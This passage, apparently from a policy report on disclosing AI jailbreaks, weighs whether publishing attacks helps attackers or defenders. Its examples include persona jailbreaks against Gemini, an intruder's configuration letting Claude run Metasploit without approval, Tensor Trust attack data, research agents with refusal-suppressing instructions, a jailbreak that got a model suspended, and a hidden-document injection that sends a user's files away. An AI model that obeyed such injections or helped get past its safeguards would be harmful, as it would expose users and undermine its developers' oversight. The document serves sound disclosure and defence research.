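Besides the reports about Boko Haram's jailbreak training, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that some former members of the group said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are relaying other people's findings and don't say where Boko Haram or the cybercriminals learned their methods.

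Google is closer to the evidence, because it sees the prompts that attackers send to Gemini. Most of the jailbreaks it describes are simple. A group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices, then asked for help finding flaws in routers. APT31's story about being a researcher is the same trick. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, carries a prompt that gives Gemini a harmless persona and then has it work out where to tap on the victim's screen. (Google's May report calls this kind of prompting "a simple form of prompt injection", but the attackers are deceiving a model they are using themselves.)

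Anyone can think of pretending to be a security professional without reading a research paper. These cases support Miessler's view that attackers learn little from publication, at least for this sort of jailbreak.

Some attackers don't need a jailbreak. A malicious program called HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for small pieces of ordinary code and puts them together on the victim's machine. Google thinks the requests would probably not look malicious out of context. When an attacker can split a task into innocent parts, publishing a jailbreak for that task gives them little extra help.

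We can learn much less from these cases about elaborate jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. Google can describe only the misuse it notices, and a simple lie in a prompt is easier to notice than a well-disguised jailbreak. It also can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Spies who want to get into a router can choose among many methods, but someone trying to get past strict biology safeguards may have none until somebody publishes one.

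### Beginners, experts and automated tools

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices (network firewalls) in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the plans, stolen data and programs that the attacker left on an openly accessible server. These files are an unusually full record of what a person with modest skills can do with public material.

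Commercial models wrote most of the attacker's programs and plans. The attacker broke in through weak passwords on FortiGate devices that were open to the internet, without using any flaw in FortiGate. Inside the victims' networks, the attacker used free tools made for security testers, including Meterpreter, which is part of Metasploit. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that a settings file on the server allowed Claude to run Metasploit modules and other such tools without asking for approval.

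The attacker's plans also referred to academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks. This shows that some criminals read the literature, though AWS doesn't say that any paper made a break-in possible.

Published software flaws were less useful. The attacker's notes list several, some years old, and record repeated failures, because victims had patched the flaw, closed the port or were running an unaffected version. When a standard exploit failed, the attacker couldn't adapt it or compile a custom one, and moved on to an easier victim. AWS judged that the operation would previously have required a larger and more skilled team.

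A complete, reliable tool was much more useful to a beginner like this than a description. The case also supports the argument against releasing offensive tools, although it can't show how far the attacker would have got with a model but no free tools. A model able to write all those scanning scripts might also have written passable substitutes for some of the tools.

Experts gain from publications in a different way. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Its members could presumably have tested any one exploit by hand, but with a model they could maintain a collection too large to manage otherwise and add newly published exploits with very little effort. Google doesn't say how many of the exploits came from public sources.

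Models also help people understand what others have published. APT41, another Chinese group, gave Gemini the instruction pages of free tools and asked for explanations and examples. This kind of help widens Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone at the lower end, because people who once couldn't have used a publication now can. But models also make discovery easier. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. People who can find flaws with AI depend less on publications, which narrows the zone at the upper end. Nobody has measured which change is larger.

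Even old, patched flaws may have become useful to attackers again. Google saw attackers experimenting with a free add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to help the model recognise similar mistakes in new code. Google didn't report whether attackers had found any this way. If this works, publishing a flaw after it has been patched could still help attackers, though defenders can give their own models the same archive.

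The evidence about HexStrike and Metasploit doesn't settle how much work a tool for writing jailbreaks would save, because both attack ordinary computers rather than language models. Such a tool would probably save hardly any work against a chatbot that accepts any user's claim to be an auditor.

### Measurements that would settle it

Developers already hold the most useful data. Each can search its records for a jailbreak, including reworded versions, and count the accounts that used it before and after publication. It would also need a comparison, because a jailbreak may spread even if its finder doesn't publish it. As an invented example, suppose a developer learns of two similar jailbreaks in the same week. One finder publishes, and the number of accounts using that jailbreak rises from 4 a week to 90. The other finder doesn't publish, and the number rises from 5 to 15. Publication would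 then have added about 76 accounts a week (a rise of 86 minus a rise of 10), if the two jailbreaks would otherwise have spread equally. Many of those accounts would belong to curious people, so the developer would also have to check how many went on to ask for something dangerous.

Finders choose which attacks to publish, so published and unpublished attacks may differ in other ways. To avoid this, a clearinghouse could randomly assign low-severity jailbreaks to be published after either 30 or 60 days. Comparing how much the two groups are used between day 30 and day 60 would then give a fair estimate of how much publication adds to use.

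Measuring how much time and skill a publication saves attackers requires an experiment with people. Researchers could ask beginners and experienced testers to get a harmless secret out of a well-defended model. Some would receive nothing, and others would receive a general description of the attack, a demonstration with the prompt blacked out, the prompt itself, or an automated tool. Comparing each group's hours with those of the people who received nothing would show which releases help beginners and which help experienced testers. If experienced testers given only the description were nearly as fast as those given the prompt, blacking out the prompt would protect mainly against beginners. The experiment would measure only the work of getting an answer from the model, so for weapons somebody would still have to judge what a person could do with the answer.

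Email providers are best placed to check whether attackers copy published injections. They could search incoming messages for published payloads and record when each one first appeared. Copies arriving within days of publication would be strong evidence against posting the full text. If almost none arrived in a year, Google's finding about websites would probably hold for email too.

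## How much publication gives defenders and students

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if somebody then uses it, for instance to test a model, train a filter or teach a class. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), more than 2,800 people took part in the HackAPrompt contest. They submitted hundreds of thousands of prompts, and the organisers hoped these would show which kinds of attack are most likely to succeed and so most need a defence. Tensor Trust, another online game, shows more clearly what people can make from such a collection.

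### Benchmarks from a game of break-ins

In Tensor Trust, each player guards an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model. The model should reply "access granted" to anyone who enters the player's secret code and refuse everyone else. Players win money by typing text that gets them into other players' accounts without the code, or that gets the model to reveal the code.

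Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences from the game in *Tensor Trust*. They also built two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models. The first uses 775 pairings of an attack with a defence to test whether a model lets in someone without the code. The second uses 569 pairings to test whether the model gives the code away.

They also checked how often each model accepted the right code, because a model that refuses everyone resists every attack but is useless to the account's owner. The smaller Llama 2 models resisted break-ins partly because they also refused correct codes. One of them rejected a correct code in a reply that called it unethical to deny someone access over a password. GPT-4 resisted break-ins much better than the other models and still usually accepted the right code.

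The comparison is unfair to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2. Toyer and colleagues kept only attacks that had fooled at least two of these three models, so the three were bound to do badly.

Some of their findings are useful even to developers who never run the benchmarks. Chatbot software usually labels the operator's instructions and the user's message differently, which ought to help the model tell them apart. Toyer and colleagues tried several ways of assigning these labels in GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the choice made little difference to how well the model resisted attacks. A company relying on the labels for protection would have had good reason to add another defense.

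Toyer and colleagues also tested a simple defence, which was to have GPT-4 check the model's replies for leaks. A filter that searches for the exact code would miss some leaks, because players sometimes got the model to hint at the code instead of stating it. On a small set of replies, half of them leaks, GPT-4 caught 84 per cent of the leaks, and 97 per cent of the replies it flagged were leaks. In a real product, where most replies leak nothing, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. If one reply in 100 were a leak and GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rates, only about a quarter of the replies it flagged would be leaks.

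The benchmarks also go out of date. Players wrote these attacks in 2023 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and developers can now train their models on them, so a model with a high score may only be recognising old attacks. Meta SecAlign, for example, did well against a fixed set of attacks, but almost all the attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it succeeded. A benchmark like Tensor Trust's can catch a product with hardly any defences, but passing it doesn't show that a product is safe.

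The game's attacks carried over to real products to some extent. Toyer and colleagues adapted three that had already shown promise to make ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) tell a joke they normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting the chatbots to give instructions for a bomb took extra work. Toyer and colleagues told the companies before publishing, as a courtesy. They named the products because websites already offered more up-to-date jailbreaks than theirs.

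### What players learned from being attacked

Tensor Trust also provides some evidence about learning. The game shows players the full text of every attack on their account and whether it succeeded, so they can repair their defences. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 563,349 attack records to study how players used this information.

When players came back within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78 per cent of the time. After the change, similar attacks became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other players over the same period.

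This is encouraging, but it measures something narrower than skill. Chen and colleagues counted attacks as similar only if their wording was nearly the same, so a player may have learned to block one text and its close copies without understanding why the attack worked. Some players may have switched to a different model. Every player could read the attacks, so the study can't show whether the full text helped more than a short description would have.

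Players also used what they read to attack other people. Of the attacks that had beaten them, they tried 10 per cent on somebody else within a week. To estimate how often players would have used such attacks anyway, Chen and colleagues looked at attacks that a player had never received but that similar players were facing at the same time. Players used only 0.03 per cent of those. In about 23 per cent of successful break-ins that didn't need the code, the attacker had received the text from someone else before first using it.

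The copying came mainly from players who were already attacking others, not from newcomers, which should reassure a lecturer more than any other result. The game also rewarded players for successful attacks, so a class that rewarded only good defences might see less copying.

Players seemed to care whether an attack had worked. They rarely reused near-misses, which the game counted as failures because the model began its reply with "access granted" but added other words. They reused outright failures even less often, about 0.7 per cent of the time. The exact text of an attack is therefore much more likely to spread if it comes with proof that it works.

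Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe an attack's technique without including its full text. Showing the full text to half of the game's players, chosen at random, and only a description to the rest could test whether people defend themselves as well with the description alone.

None of this evidence comes from a classroom. In 2008, Ford and Allen knew of no study measuring whether the thrill of restricted knowledge helps malware students learn. Asking students whether they enjoyed an attack exercise or felt more confident afterward wouldn't show whether they had become better defenders.

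A fair test of whether students need to practise attacks would assign them at random to two groups with the same number of hours. One group would attack chatbots, and the other would study recorded attacks and practise building defences. Each student would then build an assistant, and outside testers would try to break into it at the end of the course and again some months later. The testers would also have to check that the assistant did its job, because one that refused everything could otherwise get full marks. If both groups did equally well, lecturers could teach from recordings instead of having students carry out attacks.

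### What 54 papers offered defenders

Academics also publish AI agents that break into computers, and usually justify this by saying it helps defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined what 54 such papers reported about ethics and the risk of misuse. These agents, like HexStrike AI, attack networks and other software, so the results apply only indirectly to papers about jailbreaks.

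Happe and Cito collected 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, each of which presented and tested an agent that chose and carried out attacks. They found 35 of them among the 215 results of a June 2026 search of Scopus, a database of academic publications. Much of this research appears only as preprints, so they also went through papers that cited two early works in the field, which added the other 19. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and programs that only write exploits.

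They scored the papers on eleven points, including whether the authors discussed misuse, protected their experiment, reported flaws to vendors and advised defenders. Happe scored them first, then two language models repeated the scoring using the same rules. Both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the authors reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment, for instance with an isolated network | 91% |
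| A risk of misuse | 57% |
| A concrete mitigation | 15% |
| Releasing the code | 39% |
| Printing attack prompts without releasing the full code | 11% |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 7% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 17% |
| Telling the model's provider about the bypass | 0% |

The 15 per cent amounts to eight papers. Four qualified because their authors withheld the code or restricted access to it, which may keep a tool from attackers but doesn't help anyone protect a network. The other four contained advice on defending against AI attackers specifically, such as traps that hold up an agent or patterns that help an intrusion detector recognise one. One of these four teams also reported a new flaw to the vendor. All four had released their code or attack prompts, so the most specific advice came from researchers who were also open about the attack.

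Thirteen papers gave only general advice on securing systems, including at least three of the four whose authors withheld or restricted the code. Most of the agents in these papers automate known attacks, so general advice should still work against them, but defenders could have found it elsewhere.

Happe and Cito also tried a much more generous count, which found some countermeasure in 38 of the 54 papers. They counted general advice as a countermeasure and assumed that everyone who didn't mention releasing code had withheld it for safety. The gap between recognising a danger and acting on it therefore depends a good deal on which measures are counted.

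Happe and Cito's scoring also leaves out one possible benefit. In 39 of the papers, the authors argued that their agent would make up for a shortage of penetration testers or make security testing more widely available. A company that can't afford a tester might well gain from a free agent, as some companies did from Metasploit. Happe and Cito recorded these claims but didn't check whether anyone had used the agents for defence.

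The figures on bypassed safeguards need some caution because the audit covers only what authors wrote down. Some may have emailed the provider without mentioning it, so Happe and Cito treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, without accusing anyone. They suspect that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of getting the agent to work and don't think to report it. The two early works they started from both contain instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, and Happe and Cito wrote one of those works. Three teams did contact model providers about dangerous abilities they had noticed.

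A provider could use these bypasses to train a classifier, as Peng and colleagues did with single examples. Researchers had at least one working example for each of nine papers.

### What security conferences require

Most of the 54 papers appeared before security conferences tightened their rules on ethics. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, IEEE EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS. All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they ask for very different things.

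| What authors must provide | Always required | Conditional or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | USENIX Security, S&P | CCS, NDSS |
| An analysis of who is affected | USENIX Security | CCS |
| A comparison of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | S&P, CCS |
| Mitigations | USENIX Security | S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| A discussion of misuse | None | USENIX Security, CCS |
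| Details of any ethics board review | None | USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | None | USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |

USENIX Security has the strictest rules. It requires authors to describe their mitigations or list the harms they have left unmitigated, and to explain why they decided to go ahead. CCS refers authors to the same rules if their work raises ethical questions. AsiaCCS asks for none of the seven items and covers ethics in a sentence or two, which gives authors little idea of what could get a paper rejected.

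Four of the conferences, all except EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, point authors to the Menlo Report, guidance on the ethics of computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) explain how they applied the report's four principles to a program that searches for jailbreaks. Under beneficence, they tried to make the work as useful as possible to defenders while helping attackers as little as possible. Respect for persons covered people's rights and the research team's wellbeing, so they scored answers automatically to spare people from reading harmful ones. Justice meant spreading the safety benefits widely and not leaving vulnerable groups with most of the risk. Respect for law and public interest meant following disclosure norms and avoiding practices that would make abuse easier.

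The principles require authors to consider people outside the laboratory, but they don't settle whether to print a prompt. Beneficence could justify printing it so that every developer can block it, or withholding it so that nobody copies it.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will help defenders much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harms without reducing any. Only 37 per cent of the 54 papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and S&P now require, but adding one is easy. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors explicitly to advise defenders and to report bypassed safeguards to model providers. They also want providers to have enough time to respond before a new attack becomes widely known.

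The disclosure rules apply when researchers find a vulnerability, and many developers say a jailbreak isn't one. An author who accepts that view could decide not to report a jailbreak to anyone.

### Four decisions about releasing a jailbreak

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and published without notifying the companies first, reasoning that the jailbreaks used familiar kinds of framing and revealed no new technical flaw. Owiredu-Ashley released the testing framework but kept the successful prompts private because their exact wording might help attackers, although researchers can ask for them.

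These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help attackers more than the published descriptions do, it would probably help the three developers too. Sending it to them would have taken a few emails and exposed nobody. A company can still use the released framework to test its own chatbot, but it has to produce its own attacks with it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave more help to both developers and attackers in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*. On 21 January 2026 they sent their findings to the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper. They also released a library of attack templates with a blank for the harmful request, but locked the models' harmful answers in an encrypted archive for reviewers.

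Withholding the answers makes sense, since defenders rarely need them. Leaving the request blank in the templates protects much less, because people who want to misuse a template already know what they want to ask. But the templates are also the most useful material here for a small developer outside the four companies, because it can run them against its own model and train a classifier on the ones that work.

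Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026), in *Moral Combat*, defend publication as transparency. They accept that explaining how their jailbreak works could help malicious users, but believe that it also makes people aware of the problem and motivates developers to build better safeguards. Their ethics statement doesn't mention contacting a developer, and they leave defences to future work. They do warn that stricter filters could refuse people with honest moral questions, which is useful to anyone building such filters.

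Awareness can be valuable when developers don't know about a type of weakness or are ignoring it. But developers could have learned about this one from a private email a few weeks before the paper came out. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about warnings without a good countermeasure also applies here.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full set of successful templates only with the affected providers, which gave developers actual attacks to work on. They publicly released the program that found the templates, along with a few redacted examples, so other researchers could check the method. Withholding the templates gives only partial protection, because someone with the skill and computing power to run the program can generate new ones. It mainly keeps the jailbreaks from people who would copy a prompt but wouldn't run a search for one.

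Defenders differ in what they can use. A model's developer can retrain the model or update its classifier, so it gains most from working prompts, which it can receive privately. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it. It needs to know that the weakness exists and how to test its own product for it. Owiredu-Ashley's framework and Wang and colleagues' templates both provide a way to run that test. A lecturer could explain most of these attacks from the published descriptions, but students would need a working example to test whether their defences work.

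None of these authors reports that a developer used the material to fix a model. They could find out fairly easily by running the same prompts again six months later and publishing how many still worked and which developers had replied. A lower success rate wouldn't prove that the report led to fixes, since developers update their models anyway. The authors could partly allow for that by leaving a few similar prompts out of the report and checking whether those stopped working at the same rate.

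## Grading a jailbreak and deciding what to release

Researchers who withhold a prompt, or send it only to developers, have to judge how much harm it could do. In June 2026, researchers, developers and governments had no common way to grade that harm. That month, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak took a leading commercial model offline for 18 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the US government about the release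 several times beforehand and met no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

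Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities right away, so it cut everyone off that night. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

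Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people. One official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. The administration also said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", but that description doesn't show what the jailbreak could do.

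Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The statement didn't mention the exploit code, but Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June did. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

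Anthropic is the only source for those comparisons and for the statement that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, gave the company some outside support. She read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the jailbreak as minor at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the specifics.

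Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew the controls. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more restrained, saying in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his side had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

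### What each side was measuring

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it produced. If a weaker, publicly available model finds the same flaws, an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to find them. That is a good argument about the particular flaws in Amazon's report.

Anthropic's comparisons are a weaker argument about the method. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can also find, and to refuse to find ones that only it can. But a classifier often can't determine from a request to fix code which kind of flaw the code contains. A method that gets the request through when the flaws are easy to find might also get it through when they are hard to find and the model's special abilities would matter. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The most convincing evidence would be a test on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, but the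 comparisons Anthropic describes all use the flaws in Amazon's report.

The exploit code is awkward for Anthropic too, because the company described what the method had unlocked as routine defensive work. Its list of restrictions, published in July, puts developing exploits in a high-risk group that Fable 5 should refuse, regardless of what other models can do. A short demonstration may be far from a usable exploit, but officials had some reason to see it as more than a false alarm.

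The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning how dangerous models of this class were, now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same things. The two claims are compatible if the safeguards kept Fable 5's special abilities out of reach, but officials doubted that they did.

Anthropic said afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. A shared scale that required someone to try the same task on models already in public use could have given the two sides a relevant result within hours. The directive came less than a day after Amazon's first call to officials, and nobody has said publicly that the government ran such a comparison in that time.

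But officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude, which a scale wouldn't have measured. Even with a scale, they would have had to decide whether to believe tests that the company ran on its own product.

### From four scores to one level

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the results to find its level.

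Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out, since the attacker then still needs expertise. If the score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

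Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that finds only a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization is higher when an attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes 40 careful attempts and then produces an expert-level exploit would score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization.

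Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

The total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that much other software relies on. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the flaw would have let an attacker into systems that nobody knew to protect. If someone used a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because the attacker could find it with any scanner instead.

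*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more of the company's examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and getting the model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

The scale improves on how researchers often report jailbreaks. Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, welcomed it in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) because many papers measure a jailbreak only against fixed sets of forbidden prompts. A jailbreak that got answers to 95 per cent of such prompts would look alarming in a paper, but it would be CJS-0 on this scale if all the answers were in beginners' textbooks.

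### Publishing raises the score

Publishing a jailbreak can move it up a level. Suppose a specialist spends three months finding a jailbreak and tells only the developer. The jailbreak scores zero for discoverability. If she then posts the prompt, it gets the full discoverability score, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

A finder could grade the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the prompt were public. The difference is a very rough estimate of how much posting the prompt would add to the danger. It is rough because the axes are added together, so publishing adds the same number of points whether the jailbreak slightly speeds up a beginner or greatly speeds up an expert. Wider access does more harm in the second case, and the steep rise between levels only partly corrects for this.

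The draft is also ambiguous about how to score a simple trick that its finder keeps secret. A trick reported under an NDA could get the full discoverability score, because it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, or zero, because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The full score makes more sense, because the finder's silence doesn't stop someone else from thinking of the same trick.

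CNAS proposes a more useful measure for choosing a form of release. Its diffusion axis separates a publicly described technique from a posted prompt, so someone who finds a jailbreak could use it to compare a paper that redacts the prompt with one that prints it.

### Who does the grading

Developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have a conflict of interest. A low grade saves engineers' time and avoids bad publicity, and after June 2026 it may also keep a product on the market. Graders can't lower a level after adding up the scores, but this does little to stop them from scoring the axes too low in the first place. The easiest way to do that is to understate capability gain, because a score of zero there makes the other three axes irrelevant.

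Techzine saw Anthropic's proposal as an attempt to write rules that the whole industry might have to follow. Other companies have since taken up the work, and the Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as an attempt at a common method for measuring how badly a jailbreak undermines a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though the site couldn't confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

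| Question for the grader | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker newly do? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many tasks? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
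| Does it last through a long conversation or task? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

The Forum scores each component from zero to three, and the capability gain score sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. A jailbreak that adds very little to existing tools therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy and widely known. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak that gets a zero may still be harmful, and that ordinary company policies and security ratings should deal with it.

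A shared framework makes it harder for one company to invent a flattering scale, but the companies that wrote it still sell the models. The Frontier Model Forum has named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. SpaceXAI is not among them, and its model, Grok, did worst of four leading models in a public comparison of resistance to jailbreaks.

Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, published that comparison in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Rohin Shah of Google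 DeepMind told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This is a fair objection to any simple count of jailbreaks, and a reason to have someone grade their severity.

The results also show a difficulty with measuring capability gain against whatever else is available. If an attacker can get similar help from a rival model for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less. One company's weak safeguards then lower the grade of a jailbreak in another company's model without making that model any safer. The grade correctly measures what one more jailbreak adds, but if developers use it to decide what to fix, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own.

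None of the three proposals has an axis for how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. CNAS would have graders test that separately. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bounty broker 0DIN, describes an older severity score from 0 to 10 that accounts for how many vendors and models a technique affects. Someone deciding whom to warn before publishing needs to know how many vendors are affected more than whether the jailbreak rates CJS-2 or CJS-3.

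A clearinghouse could easily test whether developers grade too leniently. It could take 60 old reports, remove the models' names, and send each report to three graders, one at the developer concerned, one at a rival and one with no commercial interest. If the developers' own graders consistently gave lower scores for capability gain than the others did, outsiders should take over the grading of at least that axis.

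### Telling a government

Amazon's calls to Washington put more pressure on Anthropic than any publication deadline in this field has put on a developer, and did so without making the method public. This kind of pressure could be valuable for dangerous jailbreaks, because a responsible finder can't credibly threaten to publish them.

The pressure was also crude. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because of a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new. If developers expect a similar response to every report, they have a reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks, or to make them sign stricter NDAs.

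CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a standing process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and grade it before deciding how to respond. Responses could range from asking for a fix, to limiting access to people who have proved their identity, to taking the model offline. Testing other companies' models would have answered the central question about Fable 5.

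The two agencies would also authorise public disclosure, which is more troubling. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might find an unfixed jailbreak useful. A researcher outside the United States might ask why an American agency should decide when they can publish. The agencies could advise on timing without a veto, and the finder could still agree to keep the prompt secret.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate government officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order of 2 June provides for. These promises don't give outside finders a clear right to tell the government about a jailbreak, which a finder who has signed an NDA needs.

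### A classroom lab with a toy target

The next four cases are invented. In each, the finder has to work out who can fix the weakness, what attackers would gain, what learners need, and the least detail that would meet that need.

A lecturer builds a chatbot that guards the password to an imaginary biscuit tin. It has five levels of defence, and she wants to put the whole lab online. She controls the target and doesn't want to fix it, because its weaknesses are the point of the exercise.

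The lecturer's students need to carry out complete attacks. They also need to change a defence and see whether the attack still works, which they can't do with a video. So she should release the chatbot, its instructions and the exercises in full. She could share the solutions only with other lecturers, though that would mainly stop students from copying them.

Attackers gain little from such a lab if the techniques are already well known. The main risk is that, if she has built the chatbot on a commercial model, a solution to the fifth level may also get past that model's own safeguards. Before publishing, she should try each solution on the current products her students are likely to use, with a harmless request that those products normally refuse. If one works, she should report it to the developer and replace that level with one based on an older technique, which would teach students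 just as much.

### A recorded injection against a fixed product

A student finds that hidden text in a shared document makes an office assistant send a list of the user's files to an outside website. He reports it and makes a screen recording. Six weeks later, the vendor tells him it has fixed the problem.

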